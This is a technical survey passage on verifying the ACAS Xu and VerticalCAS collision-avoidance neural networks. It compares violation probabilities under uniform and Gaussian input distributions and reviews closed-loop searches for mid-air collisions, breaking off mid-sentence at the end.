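The rates within a pair differ by a factor of 9 to 15, and which network has the higher rate varies between pairs. A bias towards repeating the previous advisory should affect both sides equally, so it cannot explain this. At least one network in each pair probably departs from the table because of how its training went.

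Repair also requires knowing where the violations are, which the boxes from ε-ProVe or branch and bound show but a single percentage doesn't. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the boxes to retrain the network on the violating areas, or to build a shield that blocks unsafe actions there. When Katz and colleagues checked property 8 on network 2-9, their verifier found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and they planned to retrain the network to fix it.

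An engineer could use the same check to decide whether to retrain the network to satisfy property 2, by looking up inputs from the violating boxes in the original table. If the table also gives "clear of conflict" the worst score, the network has copied it correctly there, and retraining would make the copy less accurate. If the table doesn't, the network is wrong, and measuring the violation rate again after retraining would show how much of the error remains.

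## The same ACAS Xu networks under other input distributions

Since 2020, several groups have kept the ACAS Xu networks but replaced the uniform input distribution with others, mostly Gaussian (bell-shaped) ones. Much of this work also keeps property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The volume of violating inputs then stays the same, so any change in the probability of a violation comes from the distribution alone.

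### How ProbStar carries a Gaussian through a network

ProbStar, which Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues published in 2023, computes the probability that a ReLU network breaks a property when its inputs follow a truncated Gaussian, one that stops at the edges of a box. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines the object behind the name. It has a centre c, a matrix V of generators (the directions in which a point can move away from the centre), a list of linear constraints, and a Gaussian distribution for the coefficients α. It represents the points

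x = c + Vα, with Cα ≤ d

and its probability is the chance that a Gaussian draw of α satisfies the constraints. The method pushes such a set through the network as follows.

1. A layer's weights W and biases b turn x into Wx + b. The centre becomes Wc + b, the generators become WV, and the constraints on α stay as they are.
2. If a ReLU unit can receive both positive and negative values, the method splits the set in two. One copy gains the constraint that the unit's input is at least zero, and the unit passes its value on. The other copy gains the opposite constraint, and the unit's row in c and V becomes zero.
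3. After the last layer, the method adds the constraints that describe a violation and sums the probabilities of the sets that remain.

Each final set belongs to one pattern of units switched on and off, and for a fixed pattern the network is linear. The earlier example network, y = −ReLU(5x₁ − x₂) + 3 · ReLU(3x₂ − x₁), produces three sets on the unit square. When both units are on, the output is −8x₁ + 10x₂, which is negative if x₂ < 0.8x₁. When only the first unit is on, the output is always negative, and when only the second is on, it is always positive. Together, the violating parts form the triangle of area 0.4 found earlier. If x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/6, the probability of an input falling in the triangle is about 32%, compared with 40% under a uniform distribution.

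An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units and can produce a very large number of sets, so ProbStar can drop any set whose probability falls below a cut-off. It adds the probability of the dropped sets to the upper limit, because they might have contained violations. On network 2-9, a cut-off of 10⁻⁵ gave a lower limit of 0.03% and an upper limit of 10.7%, which means ProbStar dropped more than 10,000 sets. That run took eight minutes. Without a cut-off, ProbStar took 76 minutes and gave a single value of 0.10%.

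### A distribution that comes from the box

Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, specify the Gaussian input distribution they use in their comparison with ProbStar. The inputs are independent, and each has its mean at the midpoint of its range and a standard deviation equal to a third of the distance from the midpoint to the edge. For property 2, this gives the following distribution.

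| Input | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| distance to the intruder | 58,354 ft | 802 ft |
| bearing of the intruder | 0° (straight ahead) | 60° |
| relative heading of the intruder | 0° (same direction) | 60° |
| speed of the own aircraft | 1,172.5 ft/s | 9.2 ft/s |
| speed of the intruder | 30 ft/s | 10 ft/s |

This distribution was chosen for convenience. The formula computes it from the edges of the box and uses no flight data, and Goubault and Putot apply the same formula to a rocket-landing controller. For property 3, it would put the average intruder 1,650 feet away instead of 58,354, although the same aircraft would be flying in the same airspace.

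Some features of the resulting traffic come from arbitrary choices of notation. In the average encounter, a supersonic aircraft comes up behind a slow one and would reach it in about 51 seconds. The intruder is more than 90 degrees off the nose in only 13% of cases, compared with half under the uniform distribution. This may well be more realistic, since a fast aircraft mostly meets what is ahead of it, but it happens only because the ACAS Xu bearing runs from −π to π. If the designers had measured it from 0 to 2π, the same formula would have put the average intruder directly behind.

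The edges lie three standard deviations from the mean, so each input falls within its range 99.73% of the time, and all five do so 98.66% of the time. ProbStar doesn't rescale for the 1.34% of the probability outside the box. For example, network 1-9, for which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and τ is 100 seconds, breaks property 4 everywhere in its region. (Clear of conflict is a reasonable answer there, because the aircraft won't lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds.) Goubault and Putot give the probability as exactly 1, but ProbStar gives 0.989244. Property 4 fixes the relative heading, so only four inputs vary, and the probability that all four fall within their ranges is 0.9973⁴, or 0.98924.

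That result also shows that ProbStar's limits can be slightly wrong. With the cut-off, its limits for the same case are 0.9796 and 0.98, and the value without the cut-off lies outside them. There is no simple formula for the probability of a Gaussian under many linear constraints, so ProbStar estimates it numerically, and here the estimates are wrong by about one part in a hundred. An error of that size would barely change the violation probabilities below, which are a few per cent at most. But it means that ProbStar's limits are not strictly sound bounds, and Goubault and Putot present full guarantees as an advantage of their own method.

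### Property 2 under the Gaussian

Li and colleagues tested property 2 on nine networks in April 2026. They used their regression trees to decide where to cut and CROWN to prove the resulting boxes safe or unsafe. They drew 1,000 samples at the start and 100 in each later round. They stopped when no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵, which can still leave thousands of small boxes undecided.

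Each network took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes on a graphics card. A basic branch-and-bound method that always halves the longest side of a box did not finish on any of them within two hours. The ProbabilityBounds algorithm chooses its splits more carefully than this baseline, so the timeouts probably overstate the advantage.

For network 3-1, Li and colleagues report that the output is safe with probability between 0.923 and 0.972, so the violation probability is between 2.8% and 7.7%.

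The original property 2 forbids clear of conflict from having the highest of the five scores. Li and colleagues incorrectly write that it forbids clear of conflict as the best action, so that an output is unsafe when that score is the lowest. The lowest score does mark the best action, as *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also explains, but under Li and colleagues' wording a network would break the property whenever it correctly advised the aircraft to carry on.

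Their numbers nevertheless seem to be for the original property. Li and colleagues write out property 2 in its original form and reprint the ProbStar limits that Goubault and Putot also list. The two papers' lower limits on the violation probability agree for eight of the nine networks. For network 1-6, one paper has 0.0028 and the other has 0.0000028. The smaller figure must be right, because ProbStar's value without a cut-off is 0.0000187 and a lower limit cannot exceed it. Li and colleagues' own computed ranges also contain ProbStar's value for all nine networks.

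The table shows these results as violation probabilities, next to the uniform rates that Marzari and colleagues obtained from a million random inputs.

| Network | Uniform rate | Gaussian, ProbStar without cut-off | Gaussian, ProbStar with cut-off | Gaussian, regression trees | Gaussian, zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | not covered | 0.002% | 0.0003% to 5.3% | 0% to 1.5% | 0% to 2.0% |
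| 2-2 | 1.34% | 3.54% | 1.95% to 9.4% | 0.84% to 7.6% | 0.42% to 8.1% |
| 2-9 | 0.30% | 0.10% | 0.03% to 10.7% | 0.006% to 4.6% | 0% to 7.7% |
| 3-1 | 1.85% | 4.45% | 3.05% to 7.3% | 2.79% to 7.7% | 1.65% to 8.8% |
| 3-6 | 1.83% | 3.36% | 2.08% to 10.7% | 1.78% to 8.5% | 1.67% to 11.1% |
| 3-7 | 0.18% | 0.40% | 0.23% to 7.5% | 0.01% to 7.6% | 0.006% to 13.6% |
| 4-1 | 0.40% | 0.23% | 0.10% to 7.2% | 0.005% to 3.8% | 0.001% to 5.4% |
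| 4-7 | 1.83% | 4.10% | 2.08% to 10.8% | 2.07% to 8.7% | 1.29% to 10.6% |
| 5-3 | not listed | 2 × 10⁻⁷% | 0% to 3.3% | 0% to 2.7% | 0% to 3.9% |

The regression-tree column comes from Li and colleagues, and the zonotope column comes from Goubault and Putot. Network 1-6 has no uniform rate because the original property 2 covers only networks whose previous advisory was a turn.

The upper limits in the regression-tree column are probably about 1.34 percentage points too high. When Li and colleagues reprint ProbStar's upper limits, each is 1.34 points higher than in Goubault and Putot's version. That difference equals the probability that an input falls outside the box. Li and colleagues seem to count that probability as undecided in their own method too. None of their lower limits on safety exceeds 0.98657, the probability that an input falls inside the box, and in a separate test on other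 networks two of the lower limits are just below it, at 0.9864 and 0.9865.

### Where the two distributions differ

If the ProbStar values without a cut-off are accurate, the Gaussian raises the violation probability on five of the seven networks with a uniform rate and lowers it on the other two. The Gaussian probability is 2.6 times the uniform rate for 2-2 and a third of the uniform rate for 2-9.

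The order of the networks also changes. Among those with the lowest rates, 4-1 is the worst under the uniform distribution, followed by 2-9 and then 3-7. Under the Gaussian, 3-7 is the worst, followed by 4-1 and then 2-9. An engineer who could retrain only one of these three would therefore choose a different one under each distribution.

The proven ranges give much weaker evidence that the two distributions have different violation rates. The ranges of Li and colleagues contain the uniform rate for five of the seven networks, so they don't show a difference for those five. One of them is 3-6, where the range barely contains the uniform rate of 1.83% because its lower limit is 1.78%. The ranges exclude the uniform rate for 3-1 and 4-7, though the uniform rate for 4-7 comes from a row with a likely copying error. Goubault and Putot's ranges contain the uniform rate for all seven networks.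 ProbStar's limits with the cut-off exclude it for five, because its lower limits are higher than those of the other methods, but these limits have no strict guarantee.

Random sampling would again be the quickest way to compare the distributions, since a million draws take about as long and give about the same precision under the Gaussian as under the uniform distribution.

Network 5-3 is the exception. ProbStar gives it a violation probability of about two in a billion under the Gaussian, so finding one violation would take around 550 million Gaussian samples on average. Its uniform rate could still be much higher. In a corner of the box, where all five inputs are three standard deviations from their means, the Gaussian is about 75 million times less dense than the uniform distribution. A violating box in one corner that took up 15.5% of each input's range would have a Gaussian probability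 of two in a billion but a uniform rate of 0.009%, almost 50,000 times as high. A million uniform samples would then contain about 90 violations. The published tables don't give the uniform rate, and it can't be inferred from the Gaussian result.

Li and colleagues also tested copies of the ACAS Xu networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. ProbStar cannot handle these. The copy of 3-7 breaks property 2 with a probability of at least 5.5%, compared with 0.4% for the original. The copy of 3-1 does better than its original, with a probability of at most 1.35%, and nearly all of that probably comes from inputs outside the box. Each copy was tested on the same distribution as its original, so the differences come from the copying.

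### When the distribution is only partly known

Goubault and Putot designed their method for cases where an engineer can narrow down the input distribution but not specify it exactly. They describe each input with a *p-box*, a pair of lower and upper cumulative distribution functions that represents every distribution whose cumulative function lies between them. For example, if an input is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean between 0 and 1, the probability that it is negative is between 16% and 50%.

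To compute with a p-box, they approximate it by a finite list of intervals with weights, called a Dempster-Shafer structure. One of their examples has six intervals:

| Interval | −1 to 0.25 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The weight of an interval may lie anywhere inside it. The probability that the input is at most 0.5 is therefore at least 0.3, the total weight of the intervals entirely below 0.5, and at most 0.8, the total weight of the intervals that contain any value up to 0.5.

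Passing such intervals through a network one unit at a time loses track of how the units are related. If x₁ is between −2 and 2 and x₂ is between −1 and 1, their sum and difference each lie between −3 and 3, but they can't both be 3, because x₁ would then be 3. Goubault and Putot avoid most of this loss with zonotopes, which are shapes built from a centre and generators, like ProbStar's sets but without the extra constraints. They combine the input intervals into boxes, multiply the intervals' weights, and pass each box through the network as a zonotope, approximating each ReLU conservatively. The weights of the boxes then give lower and upper limits on the violation probability, as in branch and bound.

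For property 2, the five input ranges were cut into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 pieces, which makes 600,000 boxes, with most of the cuts in the two angles. An automatic refinement for network 1-6 also put nearly all its cuts in the angles, 81 in the bearing and 38 in the relative heading, so the networks' scores seem to depend mainly on these inputs. Each network took 40 to 52 seconds, while ProbStar with its cut-off took 140 to 505 seconds on a slightly stronger computer.

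These ACAS Xu results use the fully specified Gaussian, so they don't show how wide the limits become when the distribution is uncertain. Goubault and Putot's toy network gives a better idea. It has two inputs with the ranges just described, and one of its outputs is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is at least 2 exactly when x₁ is at least 1. The probability of this is 25% under the uniform distribution and between 6.6% and 6.7% under a Gaussian fitted to the box by the same formula. If the standard deviation of x₁ were known only to lie between 0.5 and 0.66, the probability would be between about 2.3% and 6.4%.

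Goubault and Putot's simpler interval method bounds the same probability by 20% if the inputs are independent, but only by 59% if their relationship is unknown. The true probability doesn't depend on that relationship, because only x₁ affects it. The second bound is looser because the method doesn't track that both hidden units use the same inputs. The zonotope version would track this, but it works only for independent inputs.

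### Noise in a single sensor reading

Probability can also be used to analyze ACAS Xu without knowing what traffic looks like. In *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks*, Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues (2020) investigate how to compute exactly how robust a network is to noise and inaccurate inputs, with ACAS Xu as their case study. Like Marzari and colleagues, they are concerned that sampling can miss rare faults.

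Hayes Converse, Antonio Filieri, Divya Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu developed the approach into a tool called SpaceScanner. It runs the network on one input and records which ReLU units are on. This pattern defines a set of linear inequalities, and every input that satisfies them turns on the same units. The tool then looks for an input outside the regions found so far and repeats the process, adding up the regions' probabilities. The regions are the same kind of piece as ProbStar's sets, but SpaceScanner finds them one at a time.

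*Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) describes its output as bounds on the probability that a network makes inconsistent decisions under small perturbations. For example, if the true distance is 20,000 feet and the sensor is slightly off, the bounds are on the probability that the error changes the advisory. The distribution describes the sensor's errors, which an engineer can measure on a test bench, so it is much easier to justify than a distribution of encounters. However, the result holds only for that encounter, and an advisory that is stable under noise can still be wrong.

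SpaceScanner's results cannot be compared with the violation rates of property 2 because they concern a different property. Running times can be compared on the same case study, which Boetius and colleagues solve in 21 seconds on average, while SpaceScanner takes 33 minutes.

*Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* takes six random on-off patterns from the ACAS Xu networks and estimates the probability of each when every input follows a standard normal distribution. This is a reasonable test for an estimator, but the distribution is no closer to real encounters than the box-based one.

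### The link between volume and probability

If r(x) is the density ratio at an input x, V the set of violating inputs and u(x) the uniform density, then

P(violation) = ∫ r(x) u(x) dx, taken over V

The integral of u(x) alone over V is the violation rate, so

P(violation) = violation rate × average density ratio over the violating inputs

For network 2-2, the probability of a violation under the Gaussian is 2.6 times the uniform rate, so its violating inputs must on average lie nearer to the centre of the box than a random input does. The ratio is 0.3 for network 2-9, whose violations lie more towards the edges.

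If r(x) is never larger than K, its average over V can't be larger either, and

P(violation) ≤ K × violation rate

This is the only guarantee a violation rate gives about the probability of a violation in use, and it requires a value for K. With independent inputs, the joint ratio is the product of the individual inputs' ratios. If no value of any input is more than twice as likely as under the uniform distribution, K is 2⁵ = 32 for five inputs and 2²⁰, about a million, for twenty.

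To show by random sampling that the violation probability in use is below 1%, the required violation rate is 1% divided by K. The last column of the table gives the number of uniform samples, all free of violations, that would establish that rate with 99% confidence.

| Inputs | K | Required violation rate | Violation-free samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 3,200 | 15,000 |
| 9 | 512 | 1 in 51,200 | 236,000 |
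| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 105 million | 480 million |
| 784 (a small image) | about 10²³⁶ | 1 in 10²³⁸ | about 5 × 10²³⁸ |

The bound is easy to use with five input variables and still feasible with twenty, since a small network can process 480 million input points in about five minutes. It is useless for images because, even if the distribution departs from uniform by only a factor of two per pixel, the product over 784 pixels is so large that no measurable violation rate could support any claim about real images.

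Low input dimension also helps a verifier find the boxes. *BaB-prob* tests verifiers on the benchmarks of the 2025 verification competition, with small Gaussian noise around an input and a limit of two minutes per case. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, which splits the input region, settled 92% of cases, while the best method that splits on hidden units settled 48%. The corresponding figures were 42% and almost 100% on a language benchmark with 30 inputs, and 7% and 57% on a colour-image benchmark with 3,072 inputs. Input dimension doesn't fully explain these results, since splitting the input region also settled 94% of cases on one benchmark with at least 400 inputs.

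K is still too large to ignore. Network 2-2 has a violation rate of 1.34%, so with K = 32 the limit on its violation probability is 43%. For the Gaussian from the box, the ratio at the centre is 2.39 for each input and about 79 for all five, which puts the limit for 2-2 above 100%. If the whole distribution is known, a tighter limit comes from the most probable set with the same volume as the violations. That set is a ball around the mean, and it holds about 35% of the Gaussian's probability. The actual violation probability is 3.5%, so even with the whole distribution known, the limit is ten times too high if one knows only the volume of the violations and not where they are.

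A ratio of two is also optimistic for real traffic. If nearly all encounters fall within a tenth of one input's range, the ratio for that input is about 10, and if the same holds for all five inputs, K is about 100,000. Aircraft speeds and distances might well cluster like this, because crews fly at standard speeds and controllers keep aircraft apart.

The multiplication also fails if the inputs depend on each other. Suppose the intruder's bearing and relative heading are each uniform, but every intruder flies within 5 degrees of the direction straight toward the own aircraft. Each input has a ratio of 1, so the product is 1. But only 10 of the 360 degrees of heading are possible at any given bearing, so the true K is 36. If every intruder flew exactly toward the own aircraft, no finite K would exist.

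*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) addresses this problem. A copula describes how variables depend on each other, separately from how each one behaves on its own. The method takes lower and upper limits on the copula and uncertain weights on the intervals for each input, and carries both through the network layer by layer. The resulting limits hold for every distribution that fits this description. Dependence can matter a great deal. If two inputs each have a 10% chance of an extreme value, the chance that both are extreme is 1% if they are independent, and anywhere from 0% to 10% if nothing is known about how they depend on each other.

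The method has not yet been implemented or tested, and the computation it needs grows exponentially because each layer creates a new interval for every combination of the previous layer's intervals. With ten intervals for each ACAS Xu input, every unit in the first hidden layer would have 100,000 intervals, and every unit in the second would have 10²⁵⁰ unless the method merged some of them. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues expect careful merging to be necessary.

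With only five inputs, recording encounters and counting them is a more direct way to find the distribution. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 cells, few enough to fill from a large set of flight records or simulated encounters, and the counts include any dependence between the inputs. The violating boxes from a verifier could then take their weights from these cells, without a bound on the density ratio. With twenty inputs, the same grid would have 10²⁰ cells, and most would stay empty whatever the size of the data set.

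## ACAS Xu in flight: whether network errors lead to collisions

The violation rates and probabilities so far describe a network's output for a single input. In flight, ACAS Xu runs in a closed loop. Once a second, one of the 45 networks issues an advisory based on the current positions and speeds. The own aircraft turns, which changes the geometry that the next network receives. An encounter can last a minute or more, so its outcome depends on a long series of advisories.

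Most studies of this loop look for a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Below, "collision" means a near mid-air collision.

### Wrong advisories without a collision

A single wrong advisory has little effect if the next ones are right. If an aircraft flying at 700 feet per second makes a weak turn the wrong way for one second and turns back in the next, it ends up about 18 feet off its original course.

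A network can depart from its lookup table in many places and still keep the aircraft apart. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks on an early table for ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones. The networks choose the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of its states. They also took boxes of neighbouring table entries that have the same advisory and computed the share of the boxes' volume on which each network agrees with the table. The median over 45 networks was 99.66%, but one network reached only 67.03%. These shares probably overstate the agreement, because the boxes leave out the borders between advisories, where mistakes are most likely.

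They then tested whether the networks' advisories could lead to a collision. They divided the relative positions and headings into 34.6 million cells, used a verifier to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. With speeds fixed at 186 feet per second for the own aircraft and 142 for the intruder, no collision cell was reachable, and the aircraft were always at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when their altitudes met. The same calculation for the lookup table guaranteed only 781 feet, so a network that disagrees with its table isn't necessarily less safe.

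The proof depends on precise flying. If both aircraft's turn rates can be off by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation falls to 819 feet for the networks and 410 feet for the table. At 0.2 degrees per second, it falls to 475 feet for the networks and 280 feet for the table, and neither can be proved safe any longer, possibly because the cells are too coarse. Irfan and colleagues note that the official ACAS sXu table is a different one, available from standards organisations.

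### Which inputs a policy produces

A network's advisories partly determine its later inputs, so two policies that start from the same encounters face different input distributions. The range of each input is not enough to determine these distributions. Computing them requires a distribution of starting states, a model of how the aircraft move, and the networks.

The 36 networks that property 2 covers run only after a turn advisory. An encounter that starts beyond sensor range begins with the advisory "clear of conflict", so one of the other nine networks has to advise a turn first. An approaching aircraft reaches the region of property 2 only if that turn comes while the intruder is still more than 55,948 feet away. If the nine networks never advise a turn that early for a slow intruder, an approaching aircraft never reaches the violating inputs, whatever the violation rate. If they do,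 an aircraft flying towards the intruder crosses the region in about four seconds, so the 36 networks have about four chances to violate the property.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the whole loop safe. Their assumptions favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
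- The own aircraft also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and at once.
- The sensors have no errors.
- Clear of conflict means flying straight on.

A real system would also have to cope with turning intruders, slow pilots and noisy sensors, but it should at least be safe when none of these are present.

An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the networks' range. It is unsafe if the horizontal distance is below 500 feet when τ is zero. Bak and Tran consider two kinds of encounter. In level flight, τ stays at zero and only five networks run. In the other kind, τ counts down by one each second.

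Bak and Tran change the system slightly by rounding the state before each network runs. The state consists of the relative position of the aircraft, the own aircraft's heading and the two speeds. The coarsest version rounds positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The rounded system behaves like a large lookup table, so checking a network on a set of states only requires running it on a finite list of points. The method therefore works for any size or type of network.

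Many starting states never lead anywhere near a collision, so the search begins at the collisions and runs backwards:

1. Divide all unsafe states into boxes. The 500-foot circle takes 4 position squares, and there are 11 ranges of own speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, 5 last advisories and 2 cases for τ. That makes 1,267,200 boxes.
2. For one box, compute the exact set of states one second earlier. Under a fixed turn rate, positions and velocities one second apart are linear functions of each other, so this step needs no approximation.
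3. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the matching network on every rounded state in the set. Keep only the states on which it gives the advisory that leads into the box.
4. If a kept state is more than 60,760 feet out, a path runs from a legitimate start to a collision. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the kept states.
5. If no states are left, nothing leads to that box.

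If every box ends in step 5, the rounded system is safe. If the search finds a path, Bak and Tran simulate the original system, without rounding, from the path's starting point. If that simulation is safe, they halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with an unsafe encounter in the original one.

The analysis checks for a collision only once per second. At a relative speed of 2,000 feet per second, an intruder can cross the 1,000-foot-wide circle in half a second, between two checks. A "safe" result therefore does not rule out such fast passes. Bak and Tran describe how to extend the analysis to continuous time.

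### The unsafe encounters

The search found unsafe encounters within a minute, and the replays on the original networks confirmed them. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail.

| Own speed | Intruder speed | Duration | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) | about 1 minute | The own aircraft turns as soon as the intruder is in range, and they still collide |
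| 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) | about 1 minute | The own aircraft is clear of the intruder's path and turns back into it |
| 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) | 75 seconds | The own aircraft keeps turning right as their altitudes converge |
| 111 ft/s (66 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) | 159 seconds | The advisory flips from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

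None of the four collision trajectories enters the input region of property 2, 3 or 4. In all four, the own aircraft is too slow for property 2. Property 3 requires a fast intruder almost straight ahead, and property 4 requires an intruder slower than the own aircraft. A network could therefore have a violation rate of zero on all three properties and still be involved in all four collisions.

In the first encounter, no single advisory is clearly wrong. The system advises a right turn in the first second that the intruder is within range and keeps advising right turns, but a slow aircraft can't move far enough in a minute. Flying straight wouldn't have helped, because from the printed starting positions the two aircraft would have passed just under 500 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably require retraining the networks, or an additional advisory that forbids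 turning.

The second encounter is more worrying because the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind, and on straight courses the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart. The system advises weak right turns starting when the aircraft are about 54,500 feet apart, and after a minute they are 254 feet apart.

In the third encounter, ten different networks run in turn as τ counts down from 75 to 0 and the advisory changes from clear of conflict to weak right and then strong right. The final distance is 498.5 feet, barely inside the limit. This result is less certain than the others. Bak and Tran list 50 seconds as the sixth value of τ where other papers give 40, and the network changes in their trace match 50, so the simulation may have used a neighbouring network for about ten seconds. The other three encounters are in level flight, where τ is always zero,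 so the discrepancy doesn't affect them.

The fourth has the most ordinary speeds, since many aeroplanes fly at 231 knots and many drones at 66. Bak and Tran suspect a flaw in the input format. When an intruder passes directly behind, its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. The networks of Irfan and colleagues avoid this jump by taking the intruder's position as x and y coordinates.

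Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system is safe for every intruder speed when the aircraft's own speed is 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the rounding is finer. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. For own speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and the search found the third encounter. The proven range starts at 1,000 feet per second, or 592 knots, which is faster than most drones fly.

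These results concern the neural-network prototype, and Bak and Tran make no claim about the system in service. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues note in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) that the controller developed by the standards group RTCA SC-147 uses the lookup tables, not the networks. The tables might lead to some of the same unsafe encounters, such as the one in which the intruder is too fast, but establishing that would take a separate search.

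### Forward proofs from chosen starting states

Clavière and colleagues work forward from a set of encounters. They compute a region that is certain to contain every state the aircraft can reach, then check whether it touches the collision circle. A validated numerical solver bounds the aircraft's motion, including between advisories, and interval methods bound the networks' outputs.

The setting is much narrower than Bak and Tran's. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the own aircraft at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, and the intruder appears on a circle of radius 8,000 feet. Clavière and colleagues divided this circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings into 316 slices, which gave 198,764 starting boxes. When they could not prove a box safe, they split it into eight smaller ones, up to twice. After 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for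 90.3% of the starting states. The share was about 75% for intruders approaching from the left or right and between 85% and 100% elsewhere.

The remaining 9.7% are unproven but may still be safe, because the computed regions are larger than the true ones. So 9.7% is a sound upper bound on the violation rate, meaning the share of starting states, counted uniformly over the partition, that lead to a collision.

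That limit is too loose to show that the system helps, because at least 96% of the starting states would be safe even if neither aircraft ever turned. Seen from 8,000 feet, a circle with a radius of 500 feet takes up about 7 of 360 degrees, or 2%. The partition leaves out intruders heading away from the circle, which can at most double that share. The unproven states are more useful for showing where to look for problems. Clavière and colleagues suggest using them to trigger a more robust backup controller or to choose new training data.

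In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues chose ten level encounters in which the aircraft would collide if neither turned. The own aircraft can start anywhere in a box 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long around the nominal point. In seven of the ten, the intruder comes from the side, the situation in which the method of Clavière and colleagues proved the least. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use star sets, which are ProbStar's sets without the probabilities and fit the reachable states more closely than boxes do.

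Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten encounters safe. NNV took about 39 hours per encounter and nnenum about three minutes. These proofs are compatible with the collisions that Bak and Tran found. In the ten encounters, the intruder is at most three times as fast as the own aircraft, while in the three collisions with a slow own aircraft, it is 3.5 to 10 times as fast. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that their cases don't cover the whole state space. Their model also updates the advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

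In two of the ten encounters, small numerical differences caused the two tools to produce different advisories at one step. In one of these, with the intruder chasing from behind, the simulated paths differed sideways by 243 feet on average and by up to about 1,100 feet, but both tools still proved the encounter safe.

### Collision rates under uniform starting states

Simulating random encounters can estimate the collision rate, just as random sampling estimates the violation rate. Bak and Tran drew starting distances just beyond the networks' range, and drew bearings, headings and speeds uniformly from their full ranges. In level flight, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average, or about 11 per million. When τ counted down from a random value, the average was 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters.

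Bak and Tran write that slow intruders and fast own aircraft dominated the unsafe level cases, but their averages show the reverse, with the intruder at 998 feet per second and the own aircraft at 133. In 150 million simulations of level flight, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with an intruder at 390 feet per second, which is the encounter most likely to occur in practice.

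Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, built a series of benchmarks of increasing difficulty. Each fixes some of the starting values, draws the others uniformly, and runs a million simulations. They also tested intruders that turn at a constant rate throughout. The table gives the percentage of level encounters that end in a collision for three of the eight benchmarks. The original caption describes the numbers as collisions per million simulations, but several are fractions below one, which can't be collision counts. Read as percentages, the numbers give 8 collisions per million for the full benchmark, close to Bak and Tran's 11.

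| Values drawn at random | Intruder flies straight | Weak left turn | Weak right turn | Strong left turn | Strong right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both speeds | 0.5963 | 0.1924 | 0.2210 | 0.5203 | 0.9920 |
| Intruder's heading | 0.2258 | 0.5347 | 0.4785 | 2.1898 | 1.8466 |
| Everything | 0.0008 | 0.0583 | 0.0599 | 0.0411 | 0.0450 |

The same five networks have a collision rate of 0.6% in one row and less than 0.001% in another, because the sets of starting states differ. Like a violation rate, a collision rate under uniform starts therefore depends heavily on the region. It also depends heavily on whether the intruder flies straight. When everything is random, an intruder that keeps turning is 50 to 75 times as likely to collide with the own aircraft as one that flies straight. Sheikhi and Bak considered a proof for the full benchmark out of reach of the tools available in 2023.

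### A collision probability from every starting state

The proofs above ask whether a collision is possible. If the aircraft can deviate from their expected paths, some sequence of deviations will usually produce one, and the answer becomes "unsafe" even if that sequence is extremely unlikely. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, bound the probability of a collision instead. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.)

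They use VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely based on the part of ACAS X that advises climbs and descents. Each network has four inputs: the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until their horizontal distance falls below 500 feet. VerticalCAS can give nine advisories, from clear of conflict to a descent or climb of at least 2,500 feet per minute, and it has a separate network for each previous advisory.

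The method treats the loop as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. It needs random behaviour for both aircraft:

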